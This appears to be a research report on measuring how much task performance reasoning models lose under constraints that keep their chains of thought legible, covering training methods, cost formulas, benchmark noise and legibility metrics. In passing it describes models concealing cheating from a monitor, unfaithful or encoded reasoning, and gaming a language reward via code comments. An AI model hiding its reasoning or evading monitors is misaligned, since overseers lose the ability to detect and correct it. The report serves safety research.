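# Measuring the capability cost of legibility constraints on reasoning models

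## What legibility constraints are and why their cost matters

A reasoning model is a language model given extra training to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The text of those steps is the model's chain of thought, or CoT. On a hard mathematics problem, it can run to thousands of words of trial calculation, backtracking and checking, even when the answer is a single number. Developers want the steps because they make models much better at difficult tasks. The steps are also useful for safety, because a person, or a second model acting as a monitor, can read them and sometimes catch a plan to cheat or do damage before the model carries it out.

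Reading a model's chain of thought helps only if the reader can follow it and it has some connection to what the model is doing. Standard training guarantees neither. A legibility constraint is any rule or reward that a developer adopts, or any training it forgoes, to keep the chain of thought readable, in one language, or free of direct training pressure. The constraint's capability cost is the task performance the developer gives up by adopting it, or the equivalent amount of computation.

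### How a model learns to reason in writing

Nearly all leading models use the Transformer, a network design that can do only a limited number of steps in sequence each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). To continue a calculation beyond that limit, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded that sufficiently hard tasks therefore force some of the reasoning into the text. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, but it doesn't need to.

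Ordinary language models produce a chain of thought if a user asks them to work step by step. Reasoning models get much better at this through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, describes the procedure in detail. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, each with its own chain of thought. A program then checks the final answers by comparing a number with the known result or running code against tests. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the ones below it less likely.

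This group-average method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and it comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers earns a reward $r_i$, and the strength of the push it receives, its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly. If all 16 are correct, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

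DeepSeek first applied the method to a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without starting from human-written examples of reasoning. The model's average score on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

### Why the wording is free to drift

The advantage applies to the whole output, so every token in the chain of thought gets the same advantage as the final answer. If a page of clear English and a page of fragments both lead to the correct answer to the same question, both outputs earn the same reward and training reinforces both. DeepSeek did add a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, but it only required the model to put its reasoning between two designated tags and didn't constrain what the model wrote there.

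The model's wording is limited in how far it can drift because the model learned to write from an enormous quantity of human text, and because training penalizes it for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. In DeepSeek's run, this penalty was weak. The company gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference changed along with the model. Korbak and colleagues point out that earlier training methods constrained wording more tightly, because people had written or judged nearly all of the training data. They expect the constraint to weaken further as developers use more computation for the newer methods.

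How much a legibility constraint reduces capability depends on whether the model benefits from its freedom to drift in wording. If the wording drifts at random, with no effect on accuracy, preventing the drift would have little effect on capability. If the odd wording is useful, perhaps because it is shorter or because another language expresses an idea more conveniently, a constraint removes that benefit. DeepSeek's researchers leaned towards the second view when they designed R1-Zero. They left out human examples on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones. The jump in AIME scores fits that hypothesis but doesn't test it, because there was no comparable run that started from human examples.

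### Three constraints and how models breach them

The simplest legibility constraint is that a reader can follow the words and sentences of the reasoning. The best-known violations are from OpenAI's model o3, and were found when OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested it for scheming. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The words are all English, but a reader can't tell what they mean together.

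A developer may also require the reasoning to stay in one language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. This requirement is distinct from readability, because a bilingual reader might follow the mixed text without trouble. For the released model, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the intended language. DeepSeek added it to the reward for correct answers and kept it even though its ablation (a comparison of training with and without the reward) showed a slight loss of performance.

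The remaining constraint is to compute rewards only from the model's answers and actions, never from its chain of thought. If training penalizes reasoning that mentions cheating, a model can learn to stop mentioning it and go on cheating, as OpenAI found when it trained a model against a monitor. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and that the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek deliberately included the reasoning in its harmlessness reward, but based its helpfulness reward on only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

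These constraints can conflict. A developer who uses a language-consistency reward to keep the reasoning in English no longer abstains from rewarding the chain of thought, because that reward is computed from it. The harm probably depends on what the reward favors. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, argue that a reward on the reasoning text does damage when high-scoring text cannot describe the computation the task requires. Their example of a harmless rule is writing only in capital letters, since a model that plans to cheat can still write out that plan. By the same logic, a rule about language should be fairly safe for monitoring, though it could still reduce accuracy.

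### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability are easy to confuse. Legibility is how well a given reader, human or model, can follow the chain of thought. Faithfulness is how closely the chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of the model's behaviour from what it can observe, which in this report is mainly the chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term more broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026), to include evidence from actions, outputs and any other available source.

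*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a readable trace can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer as soon as it has read the question and then write a plausible justification for it. It may need the extra tokens for computation but fill them with words that do not describe that computation. Or it may hide information in word choice or word order, where an ordinary reader would not notice it. A legibility score would not detect any of these problems, and each requires a different test.

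Experiments have found gaps of this sort. In April 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). This test is harsh, because Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since shown that a hint can influence the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. The low percentages are therefore better evidence that models leave things out of their written reasoning than that the reasoning is made up.

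Monitorability can also diverge from the other two. Exame also reports a simulated security exercise in which AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra check records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop in detection. The reasoning may have supplied plausible excuses for actions that looked suspicious on their own. The result shows that giving a monitor more text, even text it can read, does not always improve oversight, although in other experiments the chain of thought has helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

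A measured loss of capability means little until it is clear what the developer gained from the constraint. A language-consistency reward, for example, improves one kind of legibility but does not by itself make the text more faithful.

### Why the size of the cost matters

AI developers compete on performance and price. Goodwill can be enough to sustain a safeguard that lowers a benchmark score by a fraction of a percent, but probably not one that doubles the cost of running a model. Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe this as a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning open to monitoring, but each may stop doing so for fear that a rival will stop first. They argue that the choice among voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements depends on the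 size of the cost relative to the benefit to society.

Nobody knows with any confidence how large the penalty for legible reasoning is. The LessWrong post, a companion to that policy paper, reports an informal poll of people who work on technical AI safety. The poll asked about models that pass internal vectors from step to step instead of words, a more radical change than a lapse into bad English. The median guess was that such models would be ten times as efficient by the time artificial general intelligence arrives, though respondents disagreed enormously. In the post's estimate, a penalty above roughly threefold would be enough for written reasoning to lose out. Both numbers are guesses, and neither measures the penalty for keeping an existing model's text in plain English. They do give an idea of how large a penalty people in the field think would lead developers to give up legible reasoning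 despite good intentions.

In a July 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues called the monitorability of chains of thought a "new and fragile opportunity". It was an opportunity because models often state their intentions outright in their reasoning, and fragile because more reinforcement learning, rewards on the reasoning text or new architectures could each destroy it. They asked developers to build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them in decisions about training and deployment. For example, a developer might return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) if monitorability fell as training went on, or reconsider an architecture that reasons without words. A developer might also accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning made the model much better aligned. These decisions require an estimate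 of how each option affects performance, which the paper did not provide.

Industry guidance since then has been similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) advises the leading developers, which the Forum represents, not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal. It suggests that a developer might turn down an algorithmic change that would raise capability slightly but make the reasoning much less legible. It leaves open what a developer should do when the capability gain is large, and recent practice is not encouraging. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that it was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models. Davies and Bearman take the release as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from AISI's own pre-deployment testing, that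 several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

OpenAI's papers use "monitorability tax" in two senses. The first is the performance a developer gives up by not training directly on the chain of thought. The second is the extra computation needed to run a smaller model that reasons at greater length, instead of an equally capable larger model that is harder to monitor.

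An older phrase, "legibility tax", was used in a different setting. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to solve grade-school mathematics problems. Rewarding correctness alone gave the highest accuracy, but people with limited time found the solutions hard to check. When the researchers also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could verify, the solutions stayed legible, and accuracy was between that of the starting model and that of the model trained only for correctness. The tax is the shortfall in accuracy relative to the correctness-only model. This measures legibility traded against accuracy, but in the worked solution given to the reader, not a private reasoning trace. The researchers were also free to reward that text directly, which the abstention rules out for a chain of thought.

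The difference matters for remedies too. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training one model purely for correctness and a second to translate its solutions into a checkable form. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) mentions a similar translator as a possible way to make unreadable reasoning monitorable. A reader can check a translated mathematics solution without the original, because the validity of a proof does not depend on its source. But a translated chain of thought is useful to a monitor only if it is faithful to the original, and the monitor cannot check this because it cannot read the original.

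## How to define and calculate the cost

The capability cost of a legibility constraint is the difference in accuracy between two models that differ only in the constraint:

$$\text{cost} = A_{\text{unconstrained}} - A_{\text{constrained}}$$

Both models start from the same checkpoint, train on the same data, and use the same amount of computation in training and when answering. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) defines a "performance tax" in the same way. Leike counts researchers' time and release delays as separate taxes, and this definition also excludes them. The cost can be negative, because alignment training has sometimes raised benchmark scores.

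The cost of a legibility constraint must be measured against the model the developer would have trained without it, not against the starting model. Using the starting model can make a cost look like a gain. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on grade-school mathematics problems translated into Ukrainian. Before this training, the model scored 53.8% and wrote about 83% of its words in Ukrainian. Unconstrained training raised the score to 70.9%, but the model reasoned almost entirely in English. When the researchers made the model's word choice less random during training, it scored 65.6% and kept 81% of its words in Ukrainian. The cost was therefore 5.3 points, the gap between this model and the unconstrained one, even though this model scored 11.8 points higher than the starting model.

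When the constraint is a language-consistency reward, the unconstrained model is the one trained without that reward. If the developer's constraint is instead to avoid rewarding the chain of thought, the unconstrained model is one trained with such a reward, so measuring the capability cost requires building the kind of model the developer wants to avoid.

### What to hold equal

A constraint can change how much a model writes, so two runs with the same number of training steps, for example, may use different amounts of computation. Suppose that after the same number of steps, an unconstrained model scores 60% and writes 8,000 tokens per question, while a constrained one scores 58.5% and writes 10,000. Suppose also that each doubling of computation, whether in training or in answering, adds 3 points.

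| Held equal | Change to the constrained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | None | 1.5 points |
| Training steps and tokens per answer | Cut its answers to 8,000 tokens | 2.5 points |
| Training and inference computation | Also train it for a fifth fewer steps, because each step costs 25% more | 3.4 points |
| Money | Also cut its training computation by 9%, to pay people who rate legibility | 3.8 points |

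The gap more than doubles between the top row and the bottom one, although the constraint is the same. If the constraint made the model write less, the corrections for length would narrow the gap instead. The definition above corresponds to the third row. Training steps are easy to count but a poor basis for comparison, because a step with longer chains of thought uses more computation. Token counts are a fair stand-in for inference computation only when the two models are the same size. Developers ultimately care about money, but prices change and differ between companies.

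The measured capability cost can also depend on the training compute budget. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. When they raised the limit on output length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model learned more slowly at first but ended up more accurate, so an early comparison would have favored the wrong limit. A constraint that lengthens reasoning could likewise appear to reduce capability much more in a short experiment than in a long one, so an estimate of capability cost should state the training budget at which it applies.

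### Converting points into computation

A gap in percentage points is simple to report but hard to interpret, because a loss of 1.5 points on an easy benchmark may mean something quite different from the same loss on a hard one. Computation provides a common unit. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used it to track progress in image recognition and found that by 2019 developers could match the 2012 model AlexNet with 44 times less computation. Jacob Hilton and colleagues later defined a model's "intrinsic performance" as the least training computation that would produce the same result.

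Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied the idea to individual techniques with a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with computation $C$, measure its performance with the technique, and estimate the computation $C'$ that would give the same performance without it. The gain is $C'/C$. Measuring a legibility constraint requires the reverse calculation, which estimates how much more computation the constrained model needs to match the unconstrained one.

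If accuracy rises by $b$ points with each doubling of computation, closing a gap of $d$ points takes $d/b$ doublings. The compute-equivalent cost is therefore

$$\frac{C'}{C} = 2^{d/b}$$

If the gap is 1.5 points and the constrained model gains 3 points per doubling of computation, it needs $2^{1.5/3}$, or about 1.41, times as much computation to close the gap. The gain per doubling, $b$, should come from the constrained model's own curve, since that is the model given the extra computation. If it gained only 2 points per doubling, the factor would be 1.68.

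The formula holds only over a short stretch of the curve, because accuracy can't rise by 3 points per doubling forever. Khatri and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve fits reinforcement learning well. In slightly changed notation, it is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_\infty - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, $R_\infty$ the ceiling that the recipe approaches with unlimited computation, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the computation that yields half the total gain, and $\gamma$ the steepness. Suppose the constrained and unconstrained recipes have the same starting accuracy, a ceiling 40 points above it and a steepness of 1, and differ only in $C_{\text{mid}}$. If the constrained model trails by 1.5 points when the unconstrained model is halfway to the ceiling, it needs 16% more computation to catch up. With the same gap, it needs 43% more when the unconstrained model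 is 90% of the way up, and nearly five times as much at 99%. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes the same effect in its own field, where better algorithms look less important when the performance threshold is easier, because older models can reach it with extra computation.

A constraint could also lower the accuracy ceiling. Extra training compute could then never recover the last few points, so the compute-equivalent cost of reaching them would be infinite. Khatri and colleagues found both kinds of effect among ordinary design choices. Length penalties and the order of the training data mostly changed how fast a model learned, while more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of their baseline recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. To find out which effect a legibility constraint has, an experimenter needs to measure each model's accuracy at several compute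 budgets, because a single pair of scores can't distinguish slower learning from a lower ceiling.

Davidson and colleagues warn that their measure depends on the model family, the benchmark and the scale. They add that extra training computation tends to improve a model in all domains, while a single technique often helps in just one. Likewise, a constraint often hurts performance in just one domain, so a factor of 1.41 on mathematics does not mean that the constrained model performs like one trained with 29% less computation when both are tested in other domains.

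The extra computation can also go into inference instead of training. Leike suggests measuring how much more of it a model needs to recover its lost score. If the model must always write two answers and submit the better one, the tax is 100%. He thinks that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch. For a system that does alignment research, he would accept a tax of ten or even a hundred times if it were still worthwhile, because such a system doesn't compete for customers.

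Running a smaller model that reasons at greater length incurs what OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measures this tax as a small loss of capability, while OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, measures it as extra computation. A developer can trade one for the other by changing how long the smaller model reasons, so a figure for either means little without the other.

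### The price of a little more legibility

A constraint is rarely all or nothing. A developer might ask for 80% of the words to be in the user's language, or 95%. Let $F(L)$ be the highest accuracy a model can reach with a legibility score of at least $L$. Plotted against $L$, this is the frontier between accuracy and legibility, and its downward slope is the price of asking for slightly more:

$$\lambda = -\frac{dF}{dL}$$

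In optimization theory, $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint "legibility at least $L$". A multiplier of 0.1 means that requiring one more point of legibility lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point. If the model would meet the requirement anyway, the multiplier is zero.

A developer who adds a legibility reward with weight $w$ is choosing how much accuracy to trade for legibility, perhaps without noticing. If training fully maximized accuracy plus $w$ times legibility, it would settle where the frontier's slope equals $w$. A plain sum of an accuracy reward and a language-consistency reward has a weight of 1, so the developer is in principle willing to lose one percentage point of accuracy to gain one percentage point of words in the target language. The actual loss may be far smaller, because the frontier may be nearly flat until the model writes almost everything in the right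 language.

In the Ukrainian experiment, raising the share of Ukrainian words from 0.3% to 81.2% lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, an average loss of about 0.07 points for each percentage point of word share. On MATH500, a harder set of 500 problems, the average loss was about 0.14 points. These averages cover a huge jump, but a developer deciding between 80% and 95% needs the rate within that range, which can't be estimated from these data. Two of the runs had nearly the same word share, 81.2% and 81.9%, and differed by 1.4 points of accuracy. Taken literally, that is 2 points of accuracy for each percentage point of word share, about thirty times the average, but a difference of 1.4 points between single runs may well be noise. Another run did worse on both accuracy and word share, so it isn't on the frontier.

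Tracing the frontier properly takes a series of runs with different requirements. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* proposes training methods that adjust the multiplier automatically, raising it when the share of target-language words starts to fall and lowering it otherwise. This has an advantage over trying different fixed weights, which miss the compromises in the middle of any stretch where the frontier curves inward. The slope of the frontier also depends on which legibility score is used, so the capability lost per point of word share can't be compared with the capability lost per point of readability.

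### How many questions

Most reported costs are small, and benchmarks are noisy. If a model answers $n$ questions once each and gets a share $p$ right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

AIME 2024, the competition on which DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 18 points either side of the score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when nine models were each run 20 times on small mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed. The upper figure looks too high for a standard deviation, since independent answers to 30 questions can't produce one above 9.1, and it may be the difference between the best and worst runs. Either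 way, a single run on AIME can't detect a capability cost of one or two points.

Asking each question several times reduces the standard error, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance into one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of the model's answers. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, the randomness of its answers accounts for two thirds of the variance with one attempt per question. Ten attempts per question, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, would then reduce the standard error on 30 problems from 9.1 points to 5.8. Unlimited attempts would only reduce it to 5.3.

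Comparing the two models question by question removes much of the rest, because both face the same easy and hard problems. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which exactly one of the two is right, and $\delta$ the gap to be detected. Miller's sample-size formula then becomes

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, \frac{q - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

The bracket depends on the error rates the experimenter will tolerate. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power), the bracket squared is 7.85. If the models disagree on 10% of questions, detecting a 1-point gap takes roughly 7,800 questions. Without pairing, two models near 50% accuracy would need about 39,000. The formula also gives the smallest gap a benchmark can reliably detect, which is about 4 points for 500 questions and the same rate of disagreement.

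Even 7,800 questions may be too few. If difficulty is evenly spread, as assumed above, a model that answers every question twice would get different results on a third of them. Comparing two models whose results differ that often takes about 26,000 questions if each model attempts each question once. Averaging over many attempts reduces this number. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that noise from the answers is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions, and that averaging away the answer noise can reveal differences several times smaller.

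Researchers often study language constraints with translated benchmarks, which contain fewer independent questions than they seem to. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in Thai will probably fail it in Japanese too. When Miller accounted for this correlation, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Test conditions can themselves create a gap between the two models' scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the same model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters, so both models should run on the same hardware and software. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and they recommend finding the best setting for each model. A constraint may change which temperature works best, in which case a setting tuned for the unconstrained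 model would exaggerate the cost. Miller advises against lowering the temperature merely to make scores less noisy, since this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variance. An experimenter can follow both recommendations by choosing each model's temperature for accuracy, using questions that are not in the final test.

### How many training runs

All of these calculations concern two particular models. With enough questions, an experimenter can be certain that one is better than the other and still not know whether the constraint is the reason. Reinforcement learning is random too, and two runs with identical settings produce models of different quality. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of $s$, and the experimenter trains $k$ models with the constraint and $k$ without, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

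$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

Adding test questions reduces this error only by shrinking the part of $s$ that comes from the testing itself. With one run of each kind and an $s$ of 1 point, the standard error is 1.4 points, however large the benchmark.

Recent experiments suggest that a spread of about 1 or 2 points between repeated runs is common. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports two runs that differed only in their random seed, with scores up to 2.1 points apart on most benchmarks and 4.0 points apart on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *DyJR* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.7 points on one hard mathematics benchmark for four training methods with three runs each, but warns that three runs measure variability poorly. Khatri and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in their fitted ceiling at about 2 points, also from three runs.

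Noise between training runs can be larger than the effect of a reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, and measured how strongly the models' behaviour depended on their reasoning. The results varied more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards. For the accuracy reward, the effect was positive in two runs and negative in the third.

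With the same tolerance for error as before, a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the number of runs of each kind needed to detect a gap $\delta$ is

$$k = 2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, \frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 1-point gap therefore takes 16 runs of each kind when the spread is 1 point, and 63 when it is 2 points. At the scale of a leading developer's models, nobody is likely to pay for even 32 full training runs to detect a gap that small.

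The uncertainty carries over into the compute-equivalent cost. Suppose three runs of each kind show a gap of 1.5 points with a spread of 1 point. Because six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.8 to 3.8 points. At 3 points per doubling of compute, the estimated factor of 1.41 could be as low as 0.84, a slight reduction in compute, or as high as 2.4.

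### Restricting, retraining and redesigning

Some experiments on the cost of legibility apply the constraint to a finished model, some train a model under it, and some redesign the whole training recipe around it. These approaches can give very different costs for the same constraint.

Restricting a finished model is the cheapest experiment to run. Constrained decoding, for example, can stop a model from switching to another script by blocking certain tokens as it writes. The model learned to reason without this restriction and gets no chance to adapt, so it will usually lose more capability than if it had been trained under the restriction from the start. But the loss may be small if the restriction is easy to get around, though the restriction then achieves little. The finished model may also have discovered good strategies because its training was unrestricted, and a model trained under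 the constraint might never find them. The estimate is directly relevant to a developer that has already trained a model and is considering adding a filter.

Training under the constraint, with everything else unchanged, comes closest to the definition at the start of this section. The reduced randomness of word choice in the Ukrainian experiment is an example of this method, because the researchers applied it during training. This kind of estimate probably also errs on the high side, because developers have tuned the rest of the recipe for unconstrained models. The rest of the recipe can matter a lot. The precision fix that Khatri and colleagues tested raised the ceiling by 9 points in their baseline recipe but made little difference to the same size of model in their improved one. The estimate can also be too low. The experiment will find almost no cost if the constraint is too weak to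 change the model's writing much, or if training stops before the unconstrained model has begun to drift.

Redesigning the system can nearly eliminate a large cost. Kim and Lee trained a small model only for correctness on grade-school mathematics, and it scored 57.0%. When they trained one model to be both correct and checkable, as in the prover-verifier games by Kirchner and colleagues, it scored 22.3%. The solver and the translator introduced in the previous section together scored 56.9%. The cost of checkability is therefore 34.7 points with joint training and 0.1 points with the solver and translator.

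The larger figure is almost certainly too high as a general estimate. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their jointly trained model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may have been another main cause of its low score. Kirchner and colleagues' original experiment, with stronger models, found a gap of about 20 points. The smaller figure is precise, because the translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test questions, but it makes the redesign look better than it is, because the system runs a second model for every answer. If the translation is as long as the solution, that roughly doubles the inference computation. At equal computation, the solver alone could have made a second attempt at each problem. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, so it is unknown how much legibility improved in return for the 0.1-point loss.

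## How legibility itself is measured

Researchers need to measure legibility as well as accuracy to know how much legibility a constraint gained for the accuracy it lost. The available measures of legibility record quite different things.

### Counting the words in each language

Language is the easiest property to measure because a program can do it without understanding the text. The Ukrainian figures in the previous section are based on the target word ratio, the share of words in the intended language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* computes it with a program that deletes everything in LaTeX, the standard notation for typing formulas. The program then splits the rest into words, discards any that are only symbols, and sorts the remainder by script. The ratio is the number of words in the target script divided by the total.

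This distinguishes Ukrainian from English because Cyrillic and Latin letters are different characters. It can't distinguish French from English, or Ukrainian from Russian. A technical term in Latin letters counts as English even in the middle of a Korean sentence. Models that mostly kept to the target language often still had 15–20% of their words counted as English. The researchers traced this to such terms and to short English phrases that structured the reasoning. Some of the published ratios also look slightly wrong. Llama's answers to Chinese grade-school problems are listed as 94.1% Chinese and 8.3% English, which adds up to 102.4%.

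Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted language switches as well, because a ratio doesn't show how often the language changes. On 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview switched language in 77.4% of its responses but wrote only 4.28% of its tokens in another language. Models can also rank differently on the two measures. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with a language-consistency reward, switched in 27.1% of responses, against 10.9% for R1-Zero, but wrote only 0.38% of its tokens outside Chinese, against 0.82% for R1-Zero.

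### Detecting the language of a line or a whole trace

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, used a classifier instead of sorting by script. They split each trace at the line breaks and had fastText, a free tool from Meta, identify the language of every line. They then calculated the entropy of the resulting mix. If $p_i$ is the share of language $i$, the entropy is

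$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

A mix of 50% English, 20% French and 30% Chinese has an entropy of 0.35 + 0.32 + 0.36, or about 1.03 using natural logarithms (1.49 using base 2). The maximum for three languages is 1.10, reached when they are evenly split, and the entropy of a single language is 0.

Entropy measures how much a model mixes languages, not whether it uses the required one. A model that answers an Arabic question entirely in English scores 0, the same as one that stays in Arabic. The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after calculating entropy. Wang and colleagues' 50/20/30 example is an average over a whole dataset. On that basis, a model that wrote half its traces in English and half in Chinese would score 0.69 even if it never mixed the two in one trace.

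Labelling whole lines misses much of the mixing within them. Li and colleagues found that QwQ's most common kind of switch was a single phrase, such as "undefined" in a Chinese sentence, and a line like that gets only one label. Wang and colleagues mark a line "unknown" when fastText's confidence is below 0.5, which usually happens when the line mixes languages or consists mostly of symbols. The classifier also confuses similar languages, so *FastSpell* (2024) adds a spell-checker to it. Wang and colleagues found that entropy rises with difficulty, for example from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.39 on college mathematics for a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some of that rise may be classifier error, since harder mathematics probably has more lines of symbols.

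Mistral, a French developer, used a simpler check to train its first reasoning model, described in *Magistral* (2025). A program runs fastText separately on the problem, the reasoning and the answer. If fastText classifies all three as the same language, the program adds 0.1 to the reward, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. The check takes little enough compute to run throughout training, but it gives only a yes or a no, so a trace mostly in French with some English passages can receive the same 0.1 as one entirely in French.

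### What disappears with the formulas

The word ratio, Li and colleagues' switch counts and Mistral's check all leave out formulas, and Mistral's also leaves out code blocks. Variables and function names use Latin letters in any language, so counting them would make a Chinese proof look half English. But in mathematics and programming, formulas and code can be most of the trace. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, of which 700 are formulas and code, and 285 of the other 300 are in the target language. Its ratio is 95%, but that figure covers only 30% of the trace.

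Deleting a block of code also deletes its comments, which may be ordinary sentences. A model rewarded for its word ratio could therefore reason in English inside code comments without lowering its score. A constraint might also lead a model to write more symbols and fewer words, which the ratio wouldn't show. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies, partly addresses this by replacing each formula or piece of code within a sentence with a placeholder word. Counting the placeholders would at least show how much of the text a language score leaves out.

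Counting tokens by language cannot detect nonsense made of English words, such as o3's "glean disclaim disclaim". In the first version of their report, in July 2026, Davies and Bearman recommended that developers publish the proportion of reasoning tokens that are human language. The revised version instead recommends publishing a score, on a standard rubric, for how easily a person can follow the reasoning, which helps with this problem.

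### Asking a reader

The best-documented rubric is in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025). A language model reads the task and the chain of thought, then grades the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning unaided. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning they would need to reach the answer. A chain of thought in a different language from the question gets 0 for legibility but can still get 4 for coverage.

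The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was tested on good traces that had been deliberately damaged, for example by encoding them or replacing words with random ones. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% to between 0 and 50%. On undamaged traces, five leading models averaged between 97.3% and 99.9%. With scores this close to the maximum, the measure could reveal a collapse in legibility but has almost no room to show that a constraint improved it. Scores also depend on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the traces, the score of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B fell from 97.3% to 93.6%, a larger change than the gap between any two models under the original judge.

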